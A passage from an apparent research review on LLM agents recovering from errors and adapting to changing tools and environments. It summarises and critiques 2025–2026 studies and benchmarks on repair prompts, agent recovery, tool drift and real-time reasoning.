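| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% | 195,000 | 219,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% | 112,000 | 231,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% | 155,000 | 255,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% | 102,000 | 223,000 |

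Arimbur concludes that repair becomes more competitive as models improve and always uses fewer tokens. The first conclusion is plausible, but the differences are small, with Llama 3.3 70B leading by four problems. In addition, the repair runs always chose the most likely token, while the fresh attempts used random sampling.

The token comparison is less convincing. Repair stopped as soon as a program passed, but Arimbur apparently generated all five fresh attempts for every problem, even when the first one worked. Stopping the fresh attempts at the first success would have used far fewer tokens.

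### Two placebo tests of feedback

A repair prompt usually contains the failed program, the test output and a request to try again. If a model does better with this prompt than in a single attempt, the improvement could come from any of these parts or just from the extra try. Two 2026 studies of small models separated these effects using placebo prompts, which resemble real feedback but contain no information about the error.

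*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-Coder models on 378 Python tasks from MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests. A model that failed a task got up to eight retries with one of four prompts. The placebo prompt showed the failed program and a notice that it was incorrect. Real feedback replaced the notice with the failing input, the expected value and the value the program returned. The table gives the share of tasks solved.

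| What the model saw when it retried | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retry | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| The task only (fresh attempt) | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failed program and notice (placebo) | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Failed program and test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, plus an instruction to diagnose the error first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

Test output appears to help the 1.5B model by 12.2 percentage points compared with no retry, but the model does 6.1 points worse with it than with fresh attempts. The four kinds of retry were statistically tied at 7B. The gap between real feedback and the placebo was 0, 2.6 and 0.8 points for the three model sizes, and none of these differences was significant.

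Verma attributes the harm to anchoring, in which a model that sees its failed program tends to write nearly the same one again. Between 33% and 68% of such retries were near-copies of the previous attempt, compared with 2–14% of fresh attempts. Gumaan likewise found that the text of a failed tool call made a repeat more likely. Adding solved examples from other tasks had no measurable effect, so longer prompts alone do not explain the loss.

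The placebo also did worse than fresh attempts with two DeepSeek-Coder models, by 13.8 points at 1.3B and 4.5 points at 6.7B. Across the six set-ups, the gap was largest for the models that solved the fewest tasks on the first attempt. Copying a draft plausibly does less harm when the draft is better, but six set-ups are too few to establish the relationship.

İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, studied only hard cases, namely 290 combinations of a task and a model in which none of eight earlier programs had passed the basic tests. The three models had 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. Each got four new tries with every prompt, and a solution had to pass further tests that never appeared in a prompt.

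| What the model saw | Solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| The task only (fresh attempt) | 26 |
| Failed program and facts from the failed tests | 26 |
| Facts from the failed tests, without the program | 15 |
| Failed program and generic bullet points (placebo) | 11 |
| Failed program only | 8 |

The facts were up to six tests that the program had failed. The placebo kept the same program, instruction and layout but replaced each fact with a general statement about requirements. It matched the real facts more closely than Verma's short notice did, although the wording and exact length still differed. Twenty-two cases were solved only with the real facts, and seven only with the placebo (p = 0.004). İşcan therefore attributes some value to the failed tests and none to seeing the old program again.

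Neither study found repair better than fresh attempts for models of this size. Both found that showing a small model its failed program worsened its results unless something else compensated. In İşcan's study, adding facts from the tests only brought the model back to the level of fresh attempts, and it made the prompt more than three times as long.

İşcan's and Verma's results are compatible, although they seem to disagree about whether test output beats a placebo. Both studies tested DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B on MBPP+. In İşcan's study, the model solved six of 60 hard cases with facts and one with the placebo. In Verma's, it solved 2.4 percentage points more tasks with real feedback than with the placebo, or about nine more of the 378. Verma could not distinguish this gain from chance, but it is in the same direction as İşcan's. Selecting hard cases and using several failed tests may also have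 made an effect easier for İşcan to find.

İşcan's positive result is fragile. The difference between facts and placebo reversed in a separate sample of 60 cases. In later experiments on cases the model had nearly solved, prompts with its own near-miss program or a record of that program's execution did no better than their placebos. A small benefit from test output fits both studies better than a large benefit or none.

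### Near-perfect feedback for larger models

Test output shows what went wrong but seldom why. In an earlier study, *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave larger models much better feedback. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini used the correct answer, and the full solution where one existed, to explain the mistake, and a filter removed the final answer from the explanation. The model being tested then tried again, up to ten times, with all its earlier answers and the explanations in its context.

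The study also included a version in which the only feedback was "The answer is wrong!", much like Verma's placebo. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% with the explanations, 26.7 points more than with that message alone. The content of feedback can therefore matter a great deal when the explanation is good and the model is strong enough to use it. The study did not include a comparison with an equal number of fresh attempts, so it is unclear how much of the total improvement came from having ten tries.

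Even with this help, the models generally levelled off below the accuracy they could have reached by using all the feedback. On AIME, the best models stayed 15–25% short. Jiang and colleagues examined the problems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet never solved, even with extended thinking, and found that in most cases the model failed to follow clear and accurate feedback, while fewer failures came from faulty explanations.

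On multiple-choice questions, models also often kept choosing one or two wrong options instead of working through the list. More random sampling and a rule against repeating earlier wrong answers both helped, but did not close the gap. These results come from 2025 models answering questions with fixed answers, and newer models may follow explanations better.

### A formula for retries after a failure

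Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, offers a mathematical model of the harm done by leaving a failure in the context. An attempt consists of T tool calls, and a single mistake ruins it. On the first attempt, each call fails with probability ε₀, so the whole attempt succeeds with probability p₀ = (1 − ε₀)ᵀ. After a failure, the error rate rises to ε₁ and the chance of success falls to p₁ = (1 − ε₁)ᵀ. The chance of success within K attempts is then

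P = p₀ + (1 − p₀) × [1 − (1 − p₁)^(K−1)]

Yang applies this to a coding agent from the company Verdent, which solved 76.1% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified in one attempt and 81.2% in up to three consecutive attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, three attempts would solve 98.6%. To match the actual 81.2%, p₁ has to be 11.3%. With eight calls per attempt, this means the error rate per call rises from 3.4% to 23.9%, about sevenfold.

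Yang chose one unknown number to match one result, so the close fit is not evidence for the model. Differences in difficulty between issues could produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent always solves 70% of issues, never solves 18%, and solves the other 12% half the time. It would solve 76% on the first attempt and 80.5% within three, even if a failure had no effect on later attempts.

Yang's own figures for fresh attempts support this explanation. The agent USEagent solved 33.2% of issues in one attempt and 49.5% in five, whereas independent attempts with equal chances of success would have solved 86.7%. Another agent, OpenHands, reached 44.1% instead of the predicted 79.0%. These gaps are about twice as large as Verdent's, and the context contained no earlier failures. Yang attributes the gaps to differences in difficulty but does not allow for such differences in the Verdent calculation.

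Yang also recommends clearing the context before every retry. That advice follows from the assumption that a recorded failure always raises the error rate, so the formula cannot test it. Woo and colleagues found a counterexample in Llama models that kept calling tools after permanent errors when the failed exchange was missing. Yang's separate formula for the best number of calls per attempt has a sign error in its proof. The second derivative is negative, so the formula gives the point where Yang's approximation of success is lowest.

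### Recovery during longer tasks

An agent can easily start over when its only output is a short program. In longer work, it also changes files, settings and web pages, so starting over requires resetting the environment as well as clearing the context. If the environment can't be reset, the agent has to recover from the state its mistake created.

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, studied how often agents recover from errors without help. They examined 1,259 trajectories in which agents used websites and desktop applications. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every label. In one example, an agent looking for a flight typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar. It noticed the mistake and returned to the airline's site five steps after the error began.

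Agents recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors, or 52%. The rate was 55% in the desktop and browser tasks and 33% in a separate set of web tasks that used a different model and agent. Recovery usually took two or three steps, though one took 78. When an agent visibly recognized its error, it typically did so after about one step. Correcting the error often took longer, and the time it took varied much more.

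They also looked at what happened after a successful recovery. They paired each error an agent had recovered from with every later error in the same run, which gave 613 pairs:

| Later error | Pairs | Agent recovered from it |
|---|---|---|
| Same type as the earlier one | 200 | 76.0% |
| Different type | 413 | 47.5% |
| All | 613 | 56.8% |

Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what worked the first time. They may, since the earlier solution is still in the context. But every pair begins with a recovery, so the figures do not show how the same agents would have done without an earlier recovery. Some types of error are also easier to fix than others. If an agent often types into the wrong field and easily corrects it, this error will produce many same-type pairs with a high recovery rate, even if the agent learns nothing. Runs with many errors also contribute more pairs.

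The same agents sometimes repeated a type of mistake they had already fixed.

Recovering from only some errors did little to help agents complete a task. Agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, 18% of those in which they recovered from some, and 21% of those in which they recovered from none. One remaining error can cause a task to fail, although easier tasks probably also make both recovery and completion more likely.

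### Training an agent to recover

In *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model with 9 billion parameters, on its own failures. They had it attempt terminal tasks, each in a virtual machine, which let them save the exact state of the files and running programs after a failed attempt.

A much stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then took over from the saved state. It had access to the full history and the fact that the attempt had failed, but not to the hidden tests. The researchers instructed it to inspect what the first attempt had left behind, decide what to keep, and write a new check based on the original task instead of reusing the old ones. An agent's own tests can contain the same misunderstanding as its program. The researchers kept about 10,000 successful recoveries and trained the small model to imitate 6,000 of them.

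In the second stage, the small model practiced by reinforcement learning. It made 16 attempts at a task, and the software saved the final state of one that failed. The model later made 16 separate attempts to recover from that same state. Each attempt got a score relative to its group:

score = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If four of the 16 recoveries pass the tests, each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes the actions in the successful recoveries more likely. Because all 16 start with the same broken files and history, the score reflects how well the model recovered rather than a lucky starting point.

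Xie and colleagues tested the result on Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose 89 tasks require an agent to complete technical work by typing commands. The table gives pass@1, the share of tasks solved in a single run.

| Version of the 9B model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Original | 20.2% |
| After imitating recoveries | 25.8% |
| With standard reinforcement learning | 28.0% |
| With reinforcement learning on recoveries (ReTerm) | 34.8% |

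ReTerm solved 13 more tasks than the original model. It also scored 6.7 to 12.4 points higher in three other harnesses, so it had learned more than the format of its training software. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 45.2% to 58.4%.

Some of the training probably improved the model's reasoning more generally, since the model also gained 20 points on AIME 2025, a set of mathematics problems with no terminal or broken files. Better recovery may therefore not explain all of this improvement.

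To measure recovery directly, the researchers had another model sort the errors in the Terminal-Bench trajectories into five types, then checked its labels by hand. ReTerm recovered more often than the original model from all five types, but its recovery rate was still at most 32% for every type except mistakes in using commands. The other four types were wrong plans, incorrect or incomplete results, failures to catch errors through testing, and poor use of time or steps. As with the short programs, the agent was better at fixing errors that came with a specific message than errors in its understanding of the task.

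Much stronger models score far higher on this benchmark without ReTerm's training. Xie and colleagues list published scores of 65.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, 68.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 82.7% for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. These models ran in different harnesses, and newer ones have come out since. The scores also don't show how often a model recovered from mistakes or how often it avoided them.

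Terminal-Bench-Science, a later and harder benchmark from the same team, has 70 tasks based on scientists' own research. In its first published results, Claude Opus 5 solved 30.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol 22.4% and Claude Fable 5 21.4%.

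## Plans and tools that change in the middle of a task

In the repair studies, agents mostly had to recover from their own mistakes. A good plan can also stop working because circumstances change, for example when a fare rises, a warehouse loses power or a company updates one of the agent's tools. The agent then has to notice the change and decide which of its other assumptions still hold.

*STT-Arena*, a benchmark from May 2026, has 227 tasks in simulated settings such as flight booking, farm irrigation and medical deliveries. Partway through each task, a hidden event changes the environment or removes a tool. Claude Opus 4.6 did best and completed 35.39% of the tasks.

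### A trigger, an effect and a checklist

Each hidden event has a trigger, which is a condition in the simulated environment, and an effect, which is the change the software makes as soon as that condition holds. A checklist lists what must be true at the end for the agent to pass.

In the paper's flight example, a user asks for the cheapest ticket. The agent looks up the fares and picks a flight, but then the fares change and another flight becomes the cheapest. The trigger in such a task could be the agent's fare search, and the effect would be the new fares. The checklist would require the agent to book the flight that is now cheapest, so an agent that booked its original choice would fail even if the booking went through. The environment does not change while the model is thinking, unlike in Gaia2 and other benchmarks that run on a clock.

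A large Qwen model generated the environments and tasks. To make sure each change mattered, the researchers had one agent write a plan that assumed no change and another carry it out. They kept the task only if the plan failed, and three people checked the remaining tasks.

| Model | Easy (71 tasks) | Medium (67) | Hard (59) | Impossible (30) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.8% | 31.3% | 23.7% | 52.2% | 35.4% |
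| GPT-5.4 | 39.9% | 29.9% | 24.3% | 52.2% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 36.6% | 27.9% | 15.8% | 63.3% | 32.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32.9% | 20.4% | 15.3% | 45.6% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 19.7% | 13.4% | 7.3% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| STT-Agent-4B | 29.1% | 19.9% | 14.1% | 64.4% | 27.2% |

In the 30 impossible tasks, the change leaves no solution. The agent passes if another language model judges that it recognized this and told the user. Most of the stronger models did better on these tasks than on the easy ones, perhaps because they didn't have to find a new plan. An agent that declared every task impossible would score about 13% overall, slightly more than GPT-5.4 mini did. Opus 4.6 completed about 33% of the 197 tasks that still had a solution.

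An agent can also fail these tasks for reasons unrelated to the change. The researchers therefore removed the triggers, adjusted the checklists to match and reran four models. All four did better when the environments didn't change, and they ranked in a different order. The paper plots the difference in performance but doesn't give exact figures.

When a deadline passed or an item was in the wrong place, models handled it fairly well. They did much worse when one failure caused others elsewhere, such as when an outage at a central hub disrupted stock at regional warehouses. Extra attempts helped somewhat, but even with eight tries per task, the best of three models solved fewer than half of the tasks.

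### Three failures after a change

The researchers compared successful and failed trajectories and found three recurring failures, though they don't say how often each occurred.

The first is acting on an outdated picture of the environment. In the printed example, a user wants to start irrigating a field at 07:00 through three valves. The agent assumes that a schedule already exists and asks for "SCHED_C". When the tool can't find it, the agent guesses more than 20 other names, all of which fail, and never considers creating a schedule. (The paper's main text describes this case as a blocked route, but the printed trajectory is about irrigation.) This is an odd example of stale information, because nothing in the record shows that a schedule ever existed, so the agent's assumption may have been wrong from the start.

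Agents also misread the cause of a change. In one run, an agent plans a trip from Shanghai to Paris through Amsterdam. While it is booking, a new rule requires passengers with this user's type of passport to have a transit visa for Amsterdam. The booking tool rejects the passenger as "ineligible for this routing". The agent tries other formats for the passenger and flight numbers, then checks whether the flight still has seats. It does, so the agent assumes the rejection is a temporary fault and tries again. It then switches to a flight through Frankfurt, where the same rule applies. In Woo and colleagues' terms, the agent treated a permanent error first as correctable and then as temporary. The seat check returned accurate live output, but that output had no bearing on whether the passenger was eligible for the route.

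Finally, an agent can fail by not checking the result. For example, an agent has to deliver 500 vaccine doses to a clinic by 15:00 and reserves them at a warehouse. The warehouse's cooling then fails, which cancels the delivery. The agent notices, finds 320 doses at a second warehouse and sends those. The dispatch tool reports success and the agent declares the task complete, even though the delivery is 180 doses short and a third warehouse had 200.

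### A small model trained on edited trajectories

The researchers also trained a 4-billion-parameter model, STT-Agent-4B, to avoid these failures. They had a language model edit 2,212 training trajectories so that the agent diagnosed a failure before retrying, looked at the environment again after a change, and checked the final result. Training on these trajectories, followed by reinforcement learning, raised the model's score from 10.57% to 27.17%.

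The results do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that STT-Agent-4B outperforms frontier models. The five leading proprietary models in the study scored higher, between 31% and 35%, and the open model GLM-5.1 was very slightly ahead at 27.31%. STT-Agent-4B did beat several much larger open models, including some, such as Llama-3.3-70B and Kimi K2.5, that it also beat on the solvable tasks. It beat DeepSeek V4 Pro only because it was better at recognizing impossible tasks. On the solvable ones, DeepSeek V4 Pro completed about 23% and STT-Agent-4B about 21%. The training tasks came from the same generator as the test tasks and covered the same nine kinds of change, so the gain may not carry over to other settings.

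Before reinforcement learning, a model trained on the edited trajectories averaged 15 tool calls per task, compared with 33 for one trained on the originals. Its overall score was only two points higher, and nearly all of that gain came from the impossible tasks. There is little sign that the editing made the model better at finding a new plan.

### How real tool servers change

Agents usually treat tool descriptions as static context, but the companies and volunteers who maintain the tools keep changing them. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens on servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Each server offers a set of tools with descriptions of what they do and what inputs they need.

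In weekly checks of 1,869 remote servers over three months, the share that worked fell from 73% to 52%. In a separate collection of 515 servers with published version histories, the latest versions had changed 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. The most common changes were new descriptions and new tools. Over time, servers also gained more tools, more inputs per tool and longer descriptions.

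Old versions often no longer run, so the benchmark uses simulated updates. Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote the code of 123 servers in several rounds, choosing from 11 kinds of change based on the real histories. The researchers then gave 12 models 201 tasks on the original servers and on versions after three and five rounds of changes. A language model scored how well each agent fulfilled the task, from 1 to 10. They also ran a smaller test with 86 tasks on current and older versions of 50 real servers:

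| Model | Original server | After five simulated rounds | Current real version | Older real version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | 7.56 | 6.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | 7.33 | 6.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | 7.40 | 7.10 |

GPT-5.4 lost 13.7% of its score after the simulated updates and Sonnet 4.6 14.4%, while Opus 4.6 lost only about 5%. Some weaker models' scores hardly changed, and Llama-3.3-70B's rose from 3.84 to 3.93, but these models scored poorly on every version.

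Each run starts afresh with the new tool descriptions, so stale information in the agent's context did not cause these losses. The tasks are a more likely cause. A language model wrote them for the original servers, and the researchers kept only those solvable with the original tools, so the tasks may suit those tools better than the changed ones.

The test on real versions points the same way, since the agents did better on the newer versions than on the older ones. Real updates seem to have helped, or at least the tasks fitted the current tools better. Liu, Hu and colleagues present the result as confirmation that updates cause problems, but it does not show that agents fail to keep up with them.

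In one example, a harmless update to a ticket tool changed an agent's behavior. A user wanted to see morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original tool, the agent entered the two cities and got the trains between all their stations. The updated description mentioned that another tool could look up station codes. The agent followed this hint, searched between just one station in each city, and missed the other trains, so its score fell to 5.

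Adding a tool lowered scores by almost one point on average, and rewriting a description lowered them by 0.8. Removing a tool, replacing one or trimming its inputs made almost no difference. In the three strongest models, errors in planning and in interpreting outputs each rose by about 35%, while badly formed calls did not increase much. The agents could still use the tools, but they made worse choices about which to use and in what order.

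### Telling noise from a lasting change

An agent that has learned how its tools work faces a different problem when they change. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) creates this situation by giving an agent 28 commands with names such as "fn_d588" and no descriptions. The agent has to find out by trial and error which command reads a file or lists a folder. It then completes five tasks in a row, with at most 100 actions for each.

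The researchers added three difficulties, separately and together. Seven of the 28 names could switch to different commands between tasks without notice. Each call had a 15% chance of failing. Some tasks also had a time limit of ten actions. The table shows how often agents completed all five tasks, in 20 runs per condition.

| Model | Normal names | Hidden names | Hidden, with switched names | Hidden, with random failures | Hidden, with all three difficulties |
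|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 90% | 85% | 25% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 95% | 55% | 25% | 35% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 10% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Average of 15 models | 93% | 32% | 23% | 26% | 3% |

Most of the fall from 93% to 3% that Toh and colleagues emphasize comes from hiding the names. Compared with hiding the names alone, also switching some of them lowered the average by nine percentage points, and adding random failures lowered it by six. The strongest models handled either problem well and failed only when both were combined with the time limit, which left little room to explore.

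An agent should retry a command that failed at random, but if the command has been renamed, it should look for the new name. If both problems produce the same error, as temporary and permanent failures can in ToolMaze, the agent can tell them apart only by trying again. Suppose a command fails at random 15% of the time, and there is a 5% chance that it has permanently stopped working. After one failure, the chance that the problem is permanent is 26%. It rises to 70% after two failures in a row and 94% after three. One retry is clearly worthwhile, but a fifth or sixth rarely is.

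The agents in *ScrambleToolBench* did not have to make this inference, because a random failure came with a timeout message and did not count towards the limit on actions. Even so, many did not retry. When random failures were the only added difficulty, Sonnet 5 immediately repeated 72% of the calls that had timed out, GPT-5.4 repeated 47% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 13%. Including later retries, the figures were 79%, 59% and 19%. With all three difficulties present, GPT-5.4 retried less often, perhaps because it could no longer tell what a failure meant. But across all 15 models, eventual retries fell for eight and rose for seven, including the three strongest.

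Agents also kept using old names after a switch. Qwen3.6-27B did so 3.7 times per task, Sonnet 5 2.3 times and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.9 times. Some of these calls were unavoidable, since an agent can discover a switch only by using an old name, but others were wasteful. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B had learned that a command searched for files. After a switch, the command returned empty results, and the agent kept calling it with different search patterns for several steps. An empty result is plausible for a file search, so it didn't show that the command had changed.

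### A cheap way to find a switched command

The seven names switch in a cycle, which makes it possible to find a command quickly. A smaller example with three commands shows how this works:

| Name | Before the switch | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| A | Reads a file | Contacts a server |
| B | Lists running programs | Reads a file |
| C | Contacts a server | Lists running programs |

An agent that wants to read a file calls tool A, and the output shows that A now contacts a server. In the agent's notes, C is the tool that contacts a server, so C must have a new function too. The agent calls C and gets a list of programs. According to the notes, B used to list programs, so the agent calls B, which reads the file.

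With seven switched names, this method needs at most six extra calls, while trying names at random needs 14 on average. Each task requires four commands, and the chance that at least one of them has switched is

1 − (21/28 × 20/27 × 19/26 × 18/25) ≈ 71%

On average, the switches should therefore add 0.71 × 6, or about 4.25, calls per task. In practice, they added about 19 actions per task for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 21 for Sonnet 5, between four and five times as many. When Gemini could have worked out the next step in the cycle from what it had already seen, it took that step within three actions only 11% of the time, no more often than by chance. Sonnet 5 did so 14% of the time.

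This comparison is somewhat harsh. The method works reliably only if the agent has identified all 28 commands before the first switch, and on average the two models had tried only 21 or 22 by then. Real software updates also rarely rotate names in a cycle, so an agent could fail to find this method and still adapt well to ordinary changes.

The data from Toh and colleagues are more favorable to extra reasoning than their conclusion that it leads only to more exhaustive search. With switched names, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 10% of its runs at the lowest reasoning setting and 90% at the highest, while the number of tokens per solved task stayed about the same. More reasoning did not lead either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Sonnet 5 to the shortcut, but Sonnet 5 made fewer calls to commands it had already explored.

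Written notes helped too. When agents could keep a table of what each command did, Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate with all three difficulties rose from 20% to 50%. Qwen3.6-27B also used old names less often with the table, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 used them slightly more often, perhaps because its notes were out of date.

### Hidden rules that change without notice

A switched command returns unfamiliar output, but the changes in *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) are harder to spot. An agent can discover one only if its decisions start to give worse results or it tests the environment again. In a job such as scheduling factory production, the agent sees eight numbers for each case and chooses one of four actions, from mild to drastic. A hidden rule based on three of the numbers determines how good each action is.

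Each of the 256 episodes has 12 rounds of eight cases. Before each round, the agent can test up to 16 invented cases and see the payoff of every action. After round five, six or seven, the rule changes. A different number replaces one of the three relevant ones, and one of the remaining two starts to have the opposite effect. The agent does not know whether or when this will happen.

An agent gets full credit for the best action, none for the worst and partial credit in between. Wang and colleagues then adjust for guessing:

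score = (average credit − credit from random choices) / (1 − credit from random choices)

If an agent earns 80% of the credit and random choices would earn 40%, its score is (80 − 40) / (100 − 40), or 67%. To see what the agents had learned, the researchers also asked them to describe the rule before the change and at the end. The last column combines how many of the actual changes an agent identified with how many of its claimed changes were right.

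| Model | Score | Tests per episode | Old tests repeated after the change | Recognition of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67% | 88 | 10.3 | 64% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 62% | 99 | 7.0 | 48% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53% | 113 | 16.0 | 45% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38% | 42 | 5.5 | 26% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35% | 23 | 0.7 | 10% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 21% | 13 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 8 | 1.0 | 14% |
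| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 5 | 0.2 | 6% |

Six models clearly did better than guessing before the change. In the first round after it, they lost 27 points on average, and in the last two rounds they were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level.

Repeating an old test is a direct way to look for a change, because any difference in the payoffs means that the rule has changed. GPT-6 Luna almost never did this, and in 66% of episodes it described exactly the same rule at the end as before the change. The stronger models tended to recognize more of the changes in episodes where they repeated more tests.

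Requiring seven of the models to test cases before every round raised the average number of tests from 43 to 63 but did not improve the average score, which fell by 1.4 points, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-6 Sol's score fell by almost eight points. The models may have chosen uninformative tests or drawn the wrong conclusions from good ones.

One of GPT-6 Sol's episodes shows the second problem. In a factory, a rising production rate called for milder action before the change and stronger action after it. GPT-6 Sol tested two cases that differed only in this number, and the payoffs shifted towards stronger action when the rate was rising. It still reported the old effect at the end, although it had correctly identified the new number in the rule. In a case with a sharply falling rate, it chose the most drastic action, which had the worst payoff. Across all models, agents identified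 34% of the replacements but only 11% of the reversals. Some of the difference arises because an agent gets credit for a reversal only if it knows the effect both before and after the change.

The benchmark normally removes completed cases from the context. Leaving them in raised the average score by ten points, even though some predated the change and so were out of date. Qwen3.8-27B was the exception and lost four points. It had almost stopped repeating old tests, so it may have relied too much on the old cases.

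### What it costs to check again

Every check uses time or money that the agent could spend on the task. In general, a check is worth making when

chance of a change × cost of acting on old information > cost of the check

If looking up the fares again takes one step and undoing a wrong booking takes ten, the agent should check whenever the chance of a change is above 10%. If the ticket is nonrefundable, a much smaller chance justifies checking. But agents seldom know how likely a change is.

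Checking everything soon takes too many actions. In *ScrambleToolBench*, trying all 28 commands after each switch would take 28 actions, when a task needs only four commands and a final answer. The agent uses far fewer actions if it just calls the command the task needs anyway, since the output shows whether that command has switched. This works only if the result of an action reveals the problem. In the vaccine delivery, the dispatch tool's success message was correct but didn't show that the clinic would be 180 doses short, so the agent needed a separate check.

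Even successful adaptation can take a lot of extra work. In *AdaExploreBench*, GPT-6 Sol scored about the same whether or not the rule changed, but it used 99 tests per episode with the change and 57 without.

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tests agents in a grid game where they must collect three keys and leave through a door. They see only the nearby squares, and sometimes see them wrongly. They can look further or reveal hidden squares, but each check uses energy. Hazards spread during the game, conditions change every 25 steps, and the agent jumps to another square every 50 steps. The table gives the success rate in 50 games per grid size and the average number of steps in successful games.

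| Model | 6×6 grid | 8×8 grid | 10×10 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 34%, 23 steps | 22%, 32 steps | 30%, 42 steps |
| GPT-5.2 | 48%, 35 steps | 40%, 51 steps | 26%, 85 steps |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50%, 43 steps | 28%, 37 steps | 38%, 73 steps |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48%, 31 steps | 42%, 55 steps | 32%, 53 steps |

Early in the game, GPT-5 mini spent energy on information much more often than the other models. It took the fewest steps on average in the games it won, but it never had the highest success rate. The early checks may have saved it detours later, or its average may be low partly because it won mainly the easier games. A fifth model, Qwen3-235B, spent its energy trying unknown squares instead of looking first, and won one game out of 150.

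The study also varied some of the difficulties one at a time. Moderate errors in what the agent saw seemed to help GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, while larger errors hurt Gemini 3 Flash. The study ran only five games per setting, so these results could easily be due to chance.

The evidence on drift is weaker still. In this study, drift means that the agent's own moves become less reliable and looking around uses more resources. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka did not test it separately, and in the main games it began only at step 100, when most successful runs had probably already ended.

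## When time passes while the agent thinks or waits

In the grid game, conditions change after a set number of steps, so an agent can think for any length of time before each step. Traffic, prices and web pages change as time passes, so an agent's information about them can go out of date during the seconds or minutes it spends reasoning, or in the days and weeks between two messages from a user.

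### A world that waits and a world that doesn't

Most agents train and take tests in a synchronous environment, where the world waits for the model:

```
repeat until the task ends:
    the model reads the context
    the model reasons for as long as it needs and picks an action
    the world applies the action and changes
    the harness adds the new state to the context
```

In a real-time environment, the world changes at a fixed interval, whether or not the model has finished:

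```
repeat until the task ends:
    the model starts or continues reasoning
    one interval passes
    if the model has picked an action:
        the world applies the action and changes
    otherwise:
        the world changes anyway
```

Researchers often use tokens to measure how much time passes, because the time a model takes to write is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, and a token count does not depend on the hardware.

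Suppose the world updates every 100 tokens and the model reasons for 350. The world changes at tokens 100, 200 and 300 before the model has an action, and the action takes effect at the next update, at token 400. In a game where a frog crosses a road, a car might start four squares away from the space in front of the frog and move one square per update. Stepping forward is safe at the first update, but at the fourth the frog and the car arrive in the same square.

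*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces Real-Time Reasoning Gym, a set of three games that keep running while the agent thinks. If the agent has no action ready, the game uses a default, such as continuing in the same direction. An agent that planned at length with DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.92 out of 1 when the games updated every 32,000 tokens, but 0.05 when they updated every 4,000. In one game of Snake, it planned a route from a position the snake had already left and crashed into a wall. An agent that gave short replies with DeepSeek-V3 responded in time, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder.

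Their remedy, AgileThinker, runs two models at once. One reasons at length about a frozen state of the game, while the other reads the latest state and the first model's unfinished reasoning, then picks an action before each update. AgileThinker's score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58 when the games sped up.

### Training a model against the clock

AgileThinker fixes in advance how much time the fast model gets. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, instead trained a single model to decide how long to think. They used Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 4 billion parameters, and two games, Snake and the road-crossing game Frogger. They made three changes to ordinary reinforcement learning:

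1. The model practices in the real-time loop, so it can lose by thinking too long.
2. The software inserts each new state into the context as soon as the world changes, even if the model is in the middle of its reasoning.
3. The clock starts at 1,600 tokens per update and speeds up during training. If the final interval is 50 tokens, it shrinks by about 20% every 40 training steps.

In the 350-token example, a model without inserted states would choose its move based on the original board. With inserted states, it would read newer boards at tokens 100, 200 and 300, so it could see the car coming and wait. The basic agent loop doesn't allow this because the harness adds text only after the model finishes its reply.

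The table shows the share of the maximum reward the model earned in Snake as the researchers added the changes one at a time. The last three columns cover a version of the game the model had not practiced.

| Training | Every 200 tokens | Every 100 | Every 50 | New version, 200 | New version, 100 | New version, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
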